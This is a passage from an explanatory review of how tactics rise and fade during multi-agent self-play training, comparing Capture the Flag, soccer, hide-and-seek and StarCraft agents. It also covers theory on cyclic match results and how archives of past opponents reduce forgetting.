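A rating also assumes that a player's strength is the same in all conditions. The ratings give a pair of strong human players about a 3 per cent chance of beating two final agents. The testers did better than that on changing maps and won consistently on the fixed map. They were professionals who could practise and talk to each other, so their results don't prove a cycle. But no single rating could describe their strength against the same agents on both kinds of map.

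### The missing matches between late and early agents

A direct test of forgetting would match late snapshots of the agents against early ones. Jaderberg and colleagues had these snapshots and put them in the same evaluation pool, but neither the text nor the captions of their 2018 paper give the results of such matches.

The evaluation matches may still help answer this question. If the pool had 20 players and the researchers drew each place in a match independently, a given late snapshot would face a given midway one in about 2 per cent of matches, usually with other players as their teammates. Researchers could compare the late snapshot's results in those matches with the ratings' predictions. If it did worse than predicted against snapshots that often followed their teammates, but as well as predicted against everyone else, that would suggest a weakness against that tactic.

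Random teammates would make this harder to interpret, though, and a clean match between two late copies and two midway copies would occur only about once in 80,000 matches. It would be better to arrange these matches deliberately. The final agents' lead of about 300 points over the snapshot from 180,000 games implies that they should win about 97 per cent of the matches. If they won only 60 out of 100, the ratings would greatly overstate the gap between the two versions.

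A poor result would still not prove forgetting, because the agents might never have been able to beat that snapshot reliably. To check whether they once could, researchers could save ten snapshots from across the run and have each play all the others. If the snapshot from 250,000 games beat the one from 180,000 games 90 per cent of the time, but the final agents beat the 180,000-game snapshot only 60 per cent of the time, the agents would have become worse against that opponent.

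Ten snapshots make 45 pairs, so playing 100 matches per pair would take 4,500 matches, or 1 per cent of the number each agent played in training. If the results showed a decline, researchers could then count how often each tactic appeared in the matches the final agents lost, to see whether the older agents were winning by following their teammates or by something else.

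## Tactics that came and went in soccer, hide-and-seek and StarCraft

In 2019, the year *Science* published the Capture the Flag work, researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI described three more experiments in which tactics replaced one another during training. The soccer experiment used nearly the same training method as Capture the Flag, and the hide-and-seek experiment shows most clearly how one tactic can drive out another. The StarCraft II experiment included matches between early and late agents, a comparison that Jaderberg and colleagues did not report for Capture the Flag.

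### Soccer: from chasing the ball to passing it

In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019), Liu, Lever and colleagues at DeepMind trained agents to play two-a-side soccer in a physics simulation. Each player is a sphere with two fixed arms and a box for a head. It can accelerate, turn and jump, and it kicks the ball by spinning. A match ends at the first goal or after 45 seconds.

As in Capture the Flag, the agents formed a population, here of 32, whose members copied stronger ones and evolved their own reward weights. The four players in each match came from the population at random, regardless of strength. An agent copied another if its expected win rate against that agent was below 47 per cent. To keep the population varied, the researchers allowed no copying during an agent's first 2 billion frames of learning and required at least 400 million frames between copies. They trained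 agents against current opponents instead of past ones because this used data more efficiently and was easier to run in parallel.

The agents received rewards for scoring, for running towards the ball and for moving the ball towards the opponents' goal, and a penalty for conceding. Only winning counted towards selection. The researchers tracked several statistics over training:

| Statistic | Early in training | Later |
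|---|---|---|
| Speed towards the ball | Rises quickly | Gradually falls |
| Time teammates spend at least 5 metres apart | Falls | Rises |
| Passes of any length | Steady | Steady |
| Passes over more than 10 metres | Rare | As common as interceptions at that range |

In soccer, both teammates at first ran at the ball and crowded each other. Later they spread out and began to make longer passes. The total number of passes hardly changed, so counting all passes would have hidden this shift.

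Ball chasing is easier to explain than teammate following in Capture the Flag, because the designers rewarded it directly. Running towards the ball helped new agents learn to play, and PBT then quickly reduced the relative weight of that reward. However, Liu and colleagues list no version with the same rewards and fixed weights, so the agents might have stopped chasing anyway once they had learned something better.

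Early in soccer training, the penalty for conceding a goal fell almost to zero across the population, relative to the reward for scoring, and it rose again towards the end. The researchers conclude that agents first learn to score and then add defence. In Capture the Flag, a different game with a different learning algorithm, the penalty for conceding captures also grew late in training. This similarity makes it less likely that the Capture the Flag result was an accident of copying, although the soccer researchers tracked the penalty and did not count defensive play.

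#### Testing the same situation twice

The Capture the Flag curves combine changes in how agents respond to a situation with changes in how often it arises. Liu and colleagues avoided this by placing two snapshots of one agent, taken after 5 billion and 80 billion training steps, in the same staged situation. The agent had the ball, two opponents stood in front of it, and a teammate was to its left or right.

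The early snapshot always tried to dribble, wherever its teammate was. The late one tried to pass and chose its direction based on where the teammate was. In 100 trials with the teammate on a given side, passes rose from at most 31 to at least 56, and interceptions fell from at least 90 to at most 27. In one example, the teammate passed the ball straight back, like a one-two in human soccer.

This is good evidence that the agent had learned to pass. It doesn't show whether the agent could still dribble well when passing was a bad idea. Placing an opponent in front of the teammate would have tested that.

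The researchers also tested how much an agent's choices depended on the other players. At each step, they replaced one part of what the agent observed, such as its teammate's position, with ten plausible alternatives and measured how much its choice of action changed. The ball's position had a large effect almost from the start. The other players' positions began to matter more after about 5 billion steps, when the agents were spreading out. For some time after that, the teammate's position had more influence than either opponent's.

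The same measurement could test DeepMind's claim that the Capture the Flag agents learned complementary roles, but it would need some adaptation because those agents relied on memory. Liu and colleagues could apply it only to agents without memory.

#### Three teams in a circle

Liu and colleagues needed fixed opponents to evaluate their agents. They took ten teams from earlier experiments with different training methods, each with 25 billion frames of experience, and had them play a million matches. They then used a procedure called Nash averaging to find the mix of teams that would be hardest to exploit. This mix contained three of the ten teams.

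| Match | Share won or drawn by the first team |
|---|---|
| A against B | 59.7% |
| B against C | 71.1% |
| C against A | 65.3% |

These figures count draws as successes, so they do not quite prove a cycle. If more than 19.4 per cent of the matches between A and B were draws, B won more of them than A did. The mix itself settles the matter, provided that a draw counts equally for both teams. Let g(A, B) be the share of matches A wins against B minus the share it loses. In an unexploitable mix, every team with a share must break even against the mix as a whole. For A, this means

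p_B · g(A, B) = p_C · g(C, A)

where p_B and p_C are the shares of B and C. Since both shares are positive, A can have an advantage over B only if C has one over A. The same reasoning applies to the other two teams, so the three must either beat one another in a circle or all be exactly even.

The Elo ratings did not show this. B had the highest rating of the ten teams, 1,084, and A was fifth with 1,016. The usual formula gives B a win probability of about 60 per cent against A (Liu and colleagues give 62), but B won only 40.3 per cent of its matches against A.

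The cycle shows that soccer skill at this level cannot be ranked on a single scale. To show that training was cyclical, the researchers would have had to find the same pattern among early, middle and late versions from a single run, but A, B and C were not successive snapshots of one agent.

In a tournament between the best teams from five new populations, a version with memory and a separate discount factor for each reward got the highest rating, but its results against the older teams A, B and C were more mixed. The researchers infer that their training populations were less varied than the three evaluation teams. They also suspect that agents with memory had adapted too closely to the habits of their own population. The Capture the Flag agents may have had the same problem.

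### Hide-and-seek: each tactic answers the last

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI used hide-and-seek, a game in which it is much easier to see why tactics change. They trained one to three hiders against one to three seekers in an area with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. At each step, the hiders receive a reward of 1 if no seeker can see any of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers receive the opposite. For the first 40 per cent of each game, the seekers cannot move and nobody receives these rewards, which gives the hiders time to prepare.

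Players can move objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. There is no reward for touching a box or a ramp. The agents learned by self-play, with all players sharing one policy, and the researchers used neither PBT nor evolved rewards. They found six stages:

| Stage | New tactic | What it overcomes | Games played |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Hiders flee and seekers pursue | – | From the start |
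| Fort building | Hiders lock boxes together or against walls | Pursuit | About 25 million |
| Ramp use | Seekers push a ramp to the fort and jump in | Forts | About 100 million |
| Ramp defence | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them | Ramps | About 110 million |
| Box surfing | Seekers climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the fort | Locked ramps | 380 million |
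| Surf defence | Hiders lock all the boxes and ramps before building | Surfing | Later |

These counts are approximate and come from the researchers' account of the sequence. Elsewhere, Baker and colleagues report that the default agents reached ramp defence after 132.3 million games, or 34 hours of training.

Surfing works because the simulation lets players push themselves forward even when they aren't touching the ground. A player who stands on a box and holds on to it therefore moves the box too. The researchers had expected ramp defence to be the last stage.

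Two variations of the hide-and-seek game support the idea that each tactic is a response to the one before it. In a simpler version, players could not lock ramps, but the hiders still learned to defend themselves by pulling the ramp into their room before blocking the doors. In another version, hiders could eat food for extra rewards, but only while all of them were hidden. The amount they ate rose once they could build forts, levelled off when seekers learned to use ramps, and rose again after the hiders learned to defend against ramps.

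The published curves show three independent training runs and their average. Baker and colleagues call the sequence fairly robust, as long as the game varies enough during training. All six stages appeared with teams of different sizes, three to nine boxes and random walls. Only four appeared without walls. With no walls and one player per side, only two appeared, and the hiders used boxes as movable shields while running away. A missing tactic may therefore mean that the training environment gave agents no reason or opportunity to discover it.

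#### Earlier skills in later stages

Hide-and-seek tactics accumulate more than they fade. Hiders in the last stage still build a fort and lock the ramps, but they also lock the remaining boxes. Seekers that surf still use ramps, but differently. Pushing a ramp straight up to the fort does fade as a tactic, because the hiders have locked the ramps out of reach.

This gives the hiders a reason to keep locking ramps, because seekers that can still use them would otherwise get into the fort again. But when hiders lock every ramp, seekers get little practice in moving one and might forget how.

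Baker and colleagues report no matches between seekers from late in training and hiders from the fort-building stage. Such matches would show whether this happened. They note that ratings can show whether agents improve relative to earlier versions, but not whether they do so through new tactics or better execution of old ones.

They did test agents from all six stages on five separate tasks. In one, an agent watches six boxes move behind walls to the left or right, and a small added network must read from the agent's memory how many went each way. The agent itself does no further learning. Agents from the running-and-chasing stage were very good at this, but agents from later stages had lost the ability.

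In this case the agents did forget, but they lost information about hidden objects rather than a way of playing. They presumably needed that information less once they were hiding behind locked boxes, although the researchers do not establish the cause.

Agents trained further on the other tasks, so these measure how much an agent's experience helps it learn something new. In one, an agent had to find a box, lock it and return to its starting point. Performance improved from each stage to the next, and agents from the last stage did 20 per cent better than those from the first. The stage made little difference on building tasks, where agents that had never used a tool in hide-and-seek did about as well as expert fort builders. These results are therefore weak evidence about whether the agents kept their fort-building skills.

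### StarCraft: abandoned rushes and a test against the past

In StarCraft II, players gather resources, build an army and try to destroy the opponent's buildings. DeepMind's AlphaStar learned the basics by imitating human games, then trained in a league of agents. In its January 2019 post, DeepMind says the league took the ideas of population-based training "further". The later journal article lists the Capture the Flag work as related research but doesn't present the league as a direct extension of it.

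Early in the January league, agents favoured very quick attacks with Photon Cannons or Dark Templars, which are risky but can win before the opponent is ready. As training continued, they abandoned these attacks for other strategies, such as building more workers for a stronger economy or sacrificing two flying units called Oracles to disrupt the opponent's workers.

DeepMind attributes the change to new counter-strategies that could defeat the earlier ones, but does not say which one defeated the rushes. Extra workers are unlikely to have done so, because a player who spends early resources on workers has less to spend on defence. That strategy probably became attractive only after rushes had become rare or agents had learned to survive them.

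DeepMind branched new competitors off existing ones and froze the originals, which stayed in the league as opponents. Agents could therefore stop using a strategy but keep practising against it, which was meant to keep them from forgetting how to beat it.

#### Measuring forgetting

DeepMind described a different league later that year. According to the magazine Inverse, the developers wrote that the earlier version had "stitched together agents produced by a variety of methods and algorithms". The later results therefore can't confirm what happened to the January rushes, but they are much more detailed.

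In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) compared four ways of choosing training opponents. They rated the resulting agents against a fixed set of test opponents. As an approximate measure of forgetting, they also recorded each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Training opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against a past version |
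|---|---|---|
| The current version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, with harder ones more often | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half current version, half harder past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play produced a strong agent, only 21 rating points behind the best. But at a typical point in training, it beat at least one of its past versions less than half the time. Agents that trained only against past versions forgot less but were much weaker overall. Combining the two methods came close to giving the advantages of both.

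The 46 per cent may not reflect trouble with a long-abandoned strategy. An agent should beat a very recent copy of itself only about half the time, and the measure doesn't show how old the version it beat least often was. Still, recent copies would be hard to beat under every method, and the other three methods had much higher minimums. The comparison used one map and one pairing of StarCraft's three races, over 10 billion steps.

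The full league had three main agents, one for each race, and nine "exploiters", whose job was to find weaknesses. A main agent spent 35 per cent of its games in self-play and 50 per cent against past players from the whole league. The remaining 15 per cent were for past exploiters and for old main agents that it could no longer beat, as Vinyals and colleagues explain in the article's methods section. By default, the chance of meeting a past player was proportional to

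(1 − x)^p

where x is the main agent's chance of winning and p is a positive number that determines how strongly the system favours hard opponents. With p = 2, a past player that wins 60 per cent of its games against the main agent would appear 36 times as often as one that wins 10 per cent. The system continually updated these win rates for each pair of players, so an old player could become a frequent opponent again even if its overall rating was low.

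Practice against past versions protects an agent from strategies it has already met. Adding exploiters, which look for new ones, also helped. In the simplified setting, the main agents' rating rose from 1,540 to 1,693 with exploiters that targeted them, and to 1,824 with others that looked for weaknesses across the league. A measure of how well the whole league withstood exploitation rose from 6 to 35 and then 62 per cent.

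#### Old players return for a tournament

Vinyals and colleagues then had all the players from 44 days of training, almost 900 of them, play one another. Newer main agents consistently beat older main agents and older exploiters.

Vinyals and colleagues still found cycles in which each player won at least 70 per cent of its games against the next. About 200 of these consisted entirely of main agents, and about 3 million included an exploiter. Nine hundred players form about 121 million groups of three, so the larger figure is roughly 2.5 per cent of all groups. The main agents mostly avoided the cycles that were common among the specialists around them.

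The least exploitable mix of players also changed as training progressed. Player 40, for example, entered the mix on day 20 and dropped out five days later, when it was completely dominated by newer players. At each point, recent players had most of the weight. If the league had been cycling through the same strategies, old players would have regained a large share of the weight as their strategies became effective again.

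The researchers also kept 17 opponents out of training, each following a chosen strategy such as a cannon rush or early flying units. Over time, the main agents won a majority of 160 games against more of these opponents. This is the most direct evidence that agents can stay prepared for a tactic like the abandoned rushes, though it comes from the later league.

Training penalised the StarCraft agents for departing from the policy that imitated humans, and sometimes rewarded the main agents for following a strategy from a human game. Both measures helped keep their play varied. In the simplified setting, the penalty raised the rating from 1,020 to 1,400, and the strategy rewards raised it further to 1,540. The Capture the Flag agents had no human examples to hold them to older ways of playing, so a tactic could vanish more easily once it stopped helping them win.

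AlphaStar's agents reached Grandmaster level in anonymous online games, where opponents did not know whom they were playing. Vinyals and colleagues point out that this does not directly measure how well people could exploit the agents over repeated games. The two professional testers in Capture the Flag could look for weaknesses over repeated games, and on a fixed map they learned to win consistently.

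### How the changes compare with Capture the Flag

| Game | What declined | What became more common | Known counter-tactic | Late agents tested against early ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the Flag | Teammate following | Home base defence | None reported | No results reported |
| Soccer | Ball chasing | Spreading out and long passes | None reported | No results reported |
| Hide-and-seek | Pushing ramps up to forts | Box surfing | Locking the ramps away | No results reported |
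| StarCraft II | Early rushes | Stronger economies and raids on workers | Not identified | Yes, in the later league |

In hide-and-seek, seekers stop pushing ramps up to forts because the hiders have locked the ramps away, and researchers could check this by unlocking them. Jaderberg and colleagues report no comparable counter to teammate following, so the decline of following looks more like the end of ball chasing in soccer, where agents moved on to a more useful way of working together, although Capture the Flag never rewarded following directly.

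The return of home defence does not make the Capture the Flag run a cycle either. A tactic can come back as part of a stronger strategy, as the soccer agents' renewed concern about conceding goals suggests. Match results revealed the cycle among the soccer teams, and counting tactics could not have done so.

The StarCraft comparison is the best reason to be cautious about the rising Capture the Flag ratings, because plain self-play achieved nearly the highest rating in StarCraft despite its poor record against past versions. It is less clear how closely this applies to a population of 30 agents. Vinyals and colleagues did not test a varied population without past players, so their results don't show how much of the protection against forgetting could come from variety alone.

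## What theory says about cycles, and how later systems keep old opponents

StarCraft and soccer agents became stronger overall, but some still beat one another in cycles, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Most tables of match results reflect both differences in overall strength and cycles. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that the two can always be separated in games where one side's gain is the other's loss.

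### Splitting a table of results

Let φ(v, w) be how far v's win rate against w lies above 50 per cent, in percentage points. The strength of v is its average result against all n agents in the table, with a match against itself counted as zero:

f(v) = (1/n) Σ φ(v, w), summed over w.

The difference in strength accounts for part of each result. Whatever remains is the cyclic part:

c(v, w) = φ(v, w) − [f(v) − f(w)].

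An agent's cyclic parts always add up to zero, just as every row did in the table for rock-paper-scissors.

Suppose a late snapshot of an agent wins 80 per cent of its matches against a middle snapshot and 65 per cent against an early one, and the middle snapshot wins 80 per cent against the early one. The early snapshot's strength is then (0 − 30 − 15)/3 = −15. The same calculation gives 0 for the middle snapshot and 15 for the late one.

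| Match | Points above 50% | Due to strength | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle against early | +30 | +15 | +15 |
| Late against middle | +30 | +15 | +15 |
| Late against early | +15 | +30 | −15 |

Each snapshot beats all the earlier ones, so these results contain no cycle. But the late snapshot does 15 points worse against the early one than their strengths predict, while each snapshot does 15 points better than predicted against its immediate predecessor. Training that concentrates on recent opponents could easily produce this pattern. If the late snapshot were less than 15 points stronger than the early one, the early one would win, creating a cycle. An agent can therefore lose part of its advantage over an old opponent long before that opponent starts to beat it.

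The split depends on which agents are in the table. Adding an exact copy of the early snapshot cuts the late snapshot's lead in strength over the middle one from 15 points to 7.5. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore prefer to study the set of all possible mixtures of the table's rows, which duplicates do not change. They also point out that an agent that seems simply worse than another may belong to a cycle whose other members are missing from the table.

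### Where cycles should be widest

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues asked at what skill level cycles are most common. Czarnecki and Jaderberg, who had led the Capture the Flag work together, were both co-authors.

"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proposes that the games people enjoy have the shape of a spinning top. Height represents strength, and width represents the number of similarly strong strategies that beat one another in cycles. The top is narrow at the bottom because there are few ways to lose to everybody. It is wide in the middle, where many styles of play counter one another, and narrows again near the tip, where results depend mostly on skill. The researchers argue that people keep playing a game only if practice makes them better and there are different styles to try.

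As part of their case, Czarnecki and colleagues prove that very long cycles exist. The proof uses players who signal an identity number with their opening moves, look up in a shared table which of the two should win, and then play to produce that result. If each player can send n bits before the outcome is settled, the table can arrange 2ⁿ identities in a single cycle, where each beats the next. They calculate that n is at least 1,000 for Go and 36,000 for ten minutes of a modern video game such as Quake, at 60 actions a second and one bit per action.

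This is the closest the paper comes to Capture the Flag, but it does little to explain the agents' tactics, because an agent trained to win has no reason to lose on purpose. The proof also shows only that such cycles exist, so the claim that they are most common at intermediate skill levels is based on measurements.

Those measurements cover nine games: tic-tac-toe, a version of it in which making a line loses, Connect Four, Hex on a 3×3 board, Go and Quoridor on 3×3 and 4×4 boards, and StarCraft II. They do not cover Capture the Flag.

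For the eight board games, the researchers built 2,000 players per game from standard search programs. They varied how far ahead the programs looked, made some of them try to lose, and gave each type 50 random variants. After playing all the pairs against each other, they sorted the players into layers:

1. They found the mix of players that would be hardest to exploit.
2. The players in that mix formed the top layer.
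3. They removed these players and repeated the procedure with the rest.

The number of players in a layer measures the top's width at that height. Rock, paper and scissors would share one layer, but in a transitive game each player would have its own.

In all nine games, the largest layers were at middling strength. Two other games, both from game theory, did not fit this pattern. In Blotto, where players divide a fixed number of units among several fields, the layers kept growing towards the top, and a three-card version of poker looked similar. Czarnecki and colleagues reply that theorists designed such games for study rather than enjoyment. The distinction is fair, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because its defenders could always say that a game that doesn't fit is not a real-world game. Capture the Flag, at least, is clearly a game that people play for fun.

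The choice of players also affects the shape. The researchers warn that the StarCraft data, which came from AlphaStar's league, describe the league rather than StarCraft itself. The league's earliest players look as if they were designed to lose, because later players trained to beat them and the early players never trained to defend themselves. The cycles appeared as DeepMind added specialists that looked for weaknesses.

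The paper's supplement shows how easily a wide middle can arise. In games with randomly generated results, the layers are largest at middling strength because most players are there, and more players can form more cycles. *JiangJun* (2023) found that non-transitivity was strongest at middling ratings in more than 10,000 games of Chinese chess between people on an online platform. The same effect may have contributed to this result, since players' ratings probably bunch in the middle there too.

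### Does this explain the midway peak?

Teammate following peaked midway through training, and the spinning top is widest, with the most cycles, at middling skill. The agents may have followed teammates less as they improved beyond the cyclic part of the game, but this similarity alone does not establish that.

However, the agents were already past the middle of their skill range by the middle of the training run. When they passed strong human players, less than halfway through the run, their rating had climbed almost three-quarters of the way from random play to its final level. It is unknown where that point would fall on the spinning top, because the top also includes players that try to lose and players far better than DeepMind's agents.

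The width of the top also describes how many styles can coexist, but it doesn't predict how popular any one of them will be. If many styles counter one another at middling skill, the population might use a mixture in which none stands out. A peak in the use of one tactic could even mean that the agents had become more alike.

Even if the peak did fall in the widest part, the frequency curve would not show that following was part of a cycle. Suppose the early, middle and late snapshots in the worked table follow a teammate 5, 40 and 10 per cent of the time. These frequencies fit the results in that table, but they also fit a complete circle and results that strength alone explains. Under the spinning-top account, a cycle could therefore explain the midway peak, but match results are needed to confirm it.

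A proper test would need several agents from each stage of training, because researchers cannot tell from one snapshot per stage how many styles existed side by side. Ten agents from each of ten stages would make 100 agents and 4,950 pairs. Playing 100 matches per pair would take 495,000 matches, slightly more than a single agent played in its whole training. Researchers could then sort the agents into layers. The results would support the cyclic reading if the layers were widest around the time of the peak, and if agents that often followed their teammates beat some equally strong agents and lost to others depending on style.

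### How an archive is meant to prevent forgetting

Whatever caused the peak, an agent that stops meeting a tactic may forget how to beat it. The usual remedy is to train against an archive of earlier versions:

1. The researchers save a copy of the agent at regular intervals, and the copy stops learning.
2. Before each game, a rule picks an opponent from the saved copies.
3. The current agent plays that opponent and updates only its own network.
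4. If it has begun to lose to the old copy, these games bring low rewards, and reinforcement learning pushes it to recover the lost skill.
5. The updated agent joins the archive in turn.

In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an agent that has moved from rock to paper would switch to scissors under plain self-play. Against an archive of one rock and one paper, scissors wins one game and loses the other, for an average score of zero. Paper wins one and ties the other, for an average of ½, so the agent stays with paper. Scissors becomes the better choice only once the archive has more than twice as many papers as rocks.

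The agent keeps changing its choice, but less and less often, and the archive approaches an equal mix of all three choices. No opponent can exploit that mix. This guarantee applies only to the archive as a whole, because the latest agent still makes a single choice that loses to another.

The rule for picking opponents also affects how well an archive protects against forgetting. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes fictitious self-play, in which the agent plays all its past versions equally often. In *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026), the newest copy has a fixed chance of being picked, and the remaining probability is split equally among the older copies. AlphaStar's league matched an agent more often with opponents it found hard to beat.

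The next table compares such rules for an invented agent with 100 saved copies. The agent beats 99 of them 90 per cent of the time, but its win rate against the tenth-oldest has fallen from 90 to 40 per cent.

| How the system picks opponents | Share of games against the tenth-oldest copy |
|---|---|
| Current agents only, as in Capture the Flag | 0% |
| Chance rises in proportion to how recent a copy is | 0.2% |
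| Newest copy half the time, the others equally | 0.5% |
| All copies equally | 1% |
| In proportion to (1 − win rate)² | 27% |

When all copies are equally likely to be chosen, the slip lowers the agent's average win rate by only half a percentage point, which a slight improvement against everyone else could offset. An archive alone may therefore do little to correct a weakness against one forgotten opponent. The last rule gives the weakness enough weight to be worth correcting, but the system must keep an up-to-date win rate against every copy.

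Training against an archive of old opponents also prevents only some of the forgetting. Playing against old Capture the Flag agents that followed their teammates would have kept later agents practiced at countering that tactic, but would not have made them use it themselves. For that, they might also have needed old snapshots as teammates, since an agent has more reason to stay close to a weak flag carrier.

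### What old opponents cost

According to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, the main drawback of choosing opponents from all past versions with equal probability is that the agent wastes many games on much weaker ones. One way to measure the waste is the variance of the result, x(1 − x), where x is the agent's chance of winning. The variance falls from 0.25 in an even match to about 0.01 when the agent wins 99 per cent of the time.

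*Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* gives the same explanation for its finding that agents trained against saved versions did slightly worse. These agents also did worse with a second learning algorithm, winning 28.8 per cent of games against the fixed test strategy, compared with 32.5 per cent for agents trained against their current selves. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the study did not measure cycling or forgetting.

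Testing becomes more expensive too, because a full table of results for 1,000 saved versions has almost half a million pairs.

Balduzzi and colleagues compared training methods in Blotto and a related game called differentiable Lotto, both of which are highly cyclic. With the same amount of training, agents trained against an equal mix of all earlier agents did much better than agents trained by self-play. But self-play produces a single final agent, while the other method produces a population. When the researchers entered all the agents from a self-play run as a group, self-play was still the worst method in Lotto, though by a smaller margin, and did slightly better than the equal mix in Blotto. In Blotto, then, the equal mix's advantage came more from keeping old agents for the final comparison than from training against them.

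### Why thirty current agents are not an archive

Czarnecki and colleagues also worked out how large a population must be to escape cycles. In a simplified game, every strategy beats everything in the layers below it, and cycles occur only within a layer. If the population contains every strategy in a layer, such as rock, paper and scissors, a newcomer that beats them all must come from a higher layer. If rock were the only member, paper could join by beating it, which would be no improvement. The population is therefore large enough if it has at least as many members as there are strategies in the largest layer it must get past.

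They tested this on the tables of results from their nine games. They started with a population of the weakest strategies and repeatedly replaced its oldest member with the weakest available strategy that beat the population on average. Small populations kept cycling through the same strategies. Above a critical size, which differed from game to game, almost all populations reached the best strategy. A single member was enough in a purely transitive game, but no population was large enough in a purely cyclic game.

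This may be less encouraging for DeepMind's population of 30 than it looks, because the members of Czarnecki's populations never change. Each is removed when it becomes the oldest, so the population is an archive of recent members. The 30 Capture the Flag agents all kept learning. If the agent that played "rock" learns to play "paper", the population still has 30 members but no longer contains rock.

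There is also no practical way to measure how wide the layers of such a large game are. The theory gives good reason to use varied opponents, but it can't establish that 30 agents were enough. Many systems therefore combine current opponents, which stay hard to beat, with old ones.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

The most direct test of whether old opponents reduce cycling used Core War, a game in which short programs called warriors try to crash one another inside a simulated computer. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write and modify the warriors. Each round, the system evolved a new warrior to beat the champions of the previous K rounds. The researchers varied K and did 96 runs from different starting warriors.

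They then counted the three-way cycles among the champions. Raising K from 1 to 10 reduced the total by 77 per cent. At every K, the search in each round started from all the earlier champions, so the system always had access to the old designs, and K changed only whether it also had to beat them.

All the warriors in a round fight in the same simulation, so a new warrior trains against one opponent when K = 1 and against several at once when K = 10. Some of the reduction may therefore come from the larger battles rather than the age of the opponents. The count also treats narrow and decisive wins the same.

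Kumar and colleagues also tested the champions against 317 human-written warriors that were not used in training. The share of these that a champion beat or tied rose over the rounds at every K, including K = 1. So champions became more robust even in the runs with the most cycles.

*ShuttleArena* (Ding, 2026) studied simulated badminton rallies with five independent training runs. For the first 3 million steps, the agents played mainly against recent versions of themselves. Each run then split into two branches. One continued as before, while the other drew 70 per cent of its opponents from across the agent's history (with later versions more likely), 20 per cent from its newest versions and 10 per cent from scripted players.

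The ratings of agents that trained only against recent opponents levelled off at around 3 million steps, while the ratings of agents that used the broader archive kept rising until 5 or 6 million. Individual runs varied, and the share of scripted players also rose from 5 to 10 per cent at the split, but the results are still reasonable evidence that older opponents can keep an agent improving for longer.

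Ding had 30 versions from one of the runs with the broader archive play one another, and later versions usually beat earlier ones, with some exceptions. Each result comes from 200 rallies and has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points near an even score. Thirty versions form 4,060 groups of three, so some apparent cycles would arise by chance. Ding writes only of "possible non-transitivity" and does not compare the number of cycles in the two branches, so the study is not evidence that a broader archive reduces cycling. The study also recorded how the agent's shots changed in fixed situations. It therefore reports tactics alongside a table of match results, which the published Capture the Flag analysis does not do.

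Evidence from language models trained by self-play is thinner. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) uses a repeated game between a seeker and a hider. In one run, the model learned from matches against a frozen copy of its starting version, and its results rose and fell across six checkpoints. The final version averaged about 27 points per match against a simple rule that repeats winning moves and changes losing ones, but lost to GPT-5.4 by 10 to 12 points. In later runs, the frozen opponent was the version from just before the current training round, so the model still faced one old opponent at a time. Uneven progress could come from forgetting or from chance, and matches between the checkpoints would help show which.

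In *Search Self-play* (2025), one part of the system writes questions and another learns to answer them. Reusing old questions raised the average score from 42.4 to 44.4, and also clearing the stored questions periodically raised it to 48.7. Too much old material can apparently hold a learner back. But the old questions also replaced new ones that failed a quality check, so the gain may have little to do with preventing the learner from forgetting.

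The strongest reason to doubt that old opponents are always necessary comes from *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, by Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025). They calculated each trained agent's exploitability exactly in five large games with hidden information. Over 7,000 training runs, methods based on fictitious play did no better than general-purpose policy gradient methods, which make actions that led to higher returns more likely. "Double oracle" methods, which train new agents against the hardest-to-exploit mix of earlier ones, also did no better.

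This is consistent with the Core War result, because Rudolph and colleagues measured how exploitable agents were, while Kumar and colleagues counted cycles among successive champions. An archive might prevent many cycles without making the final agent any harder to exploit than a well-tuned simpler method would. Capture the Flag, with four players who see only pixels, is far too large for an exact calculation of exploitability.
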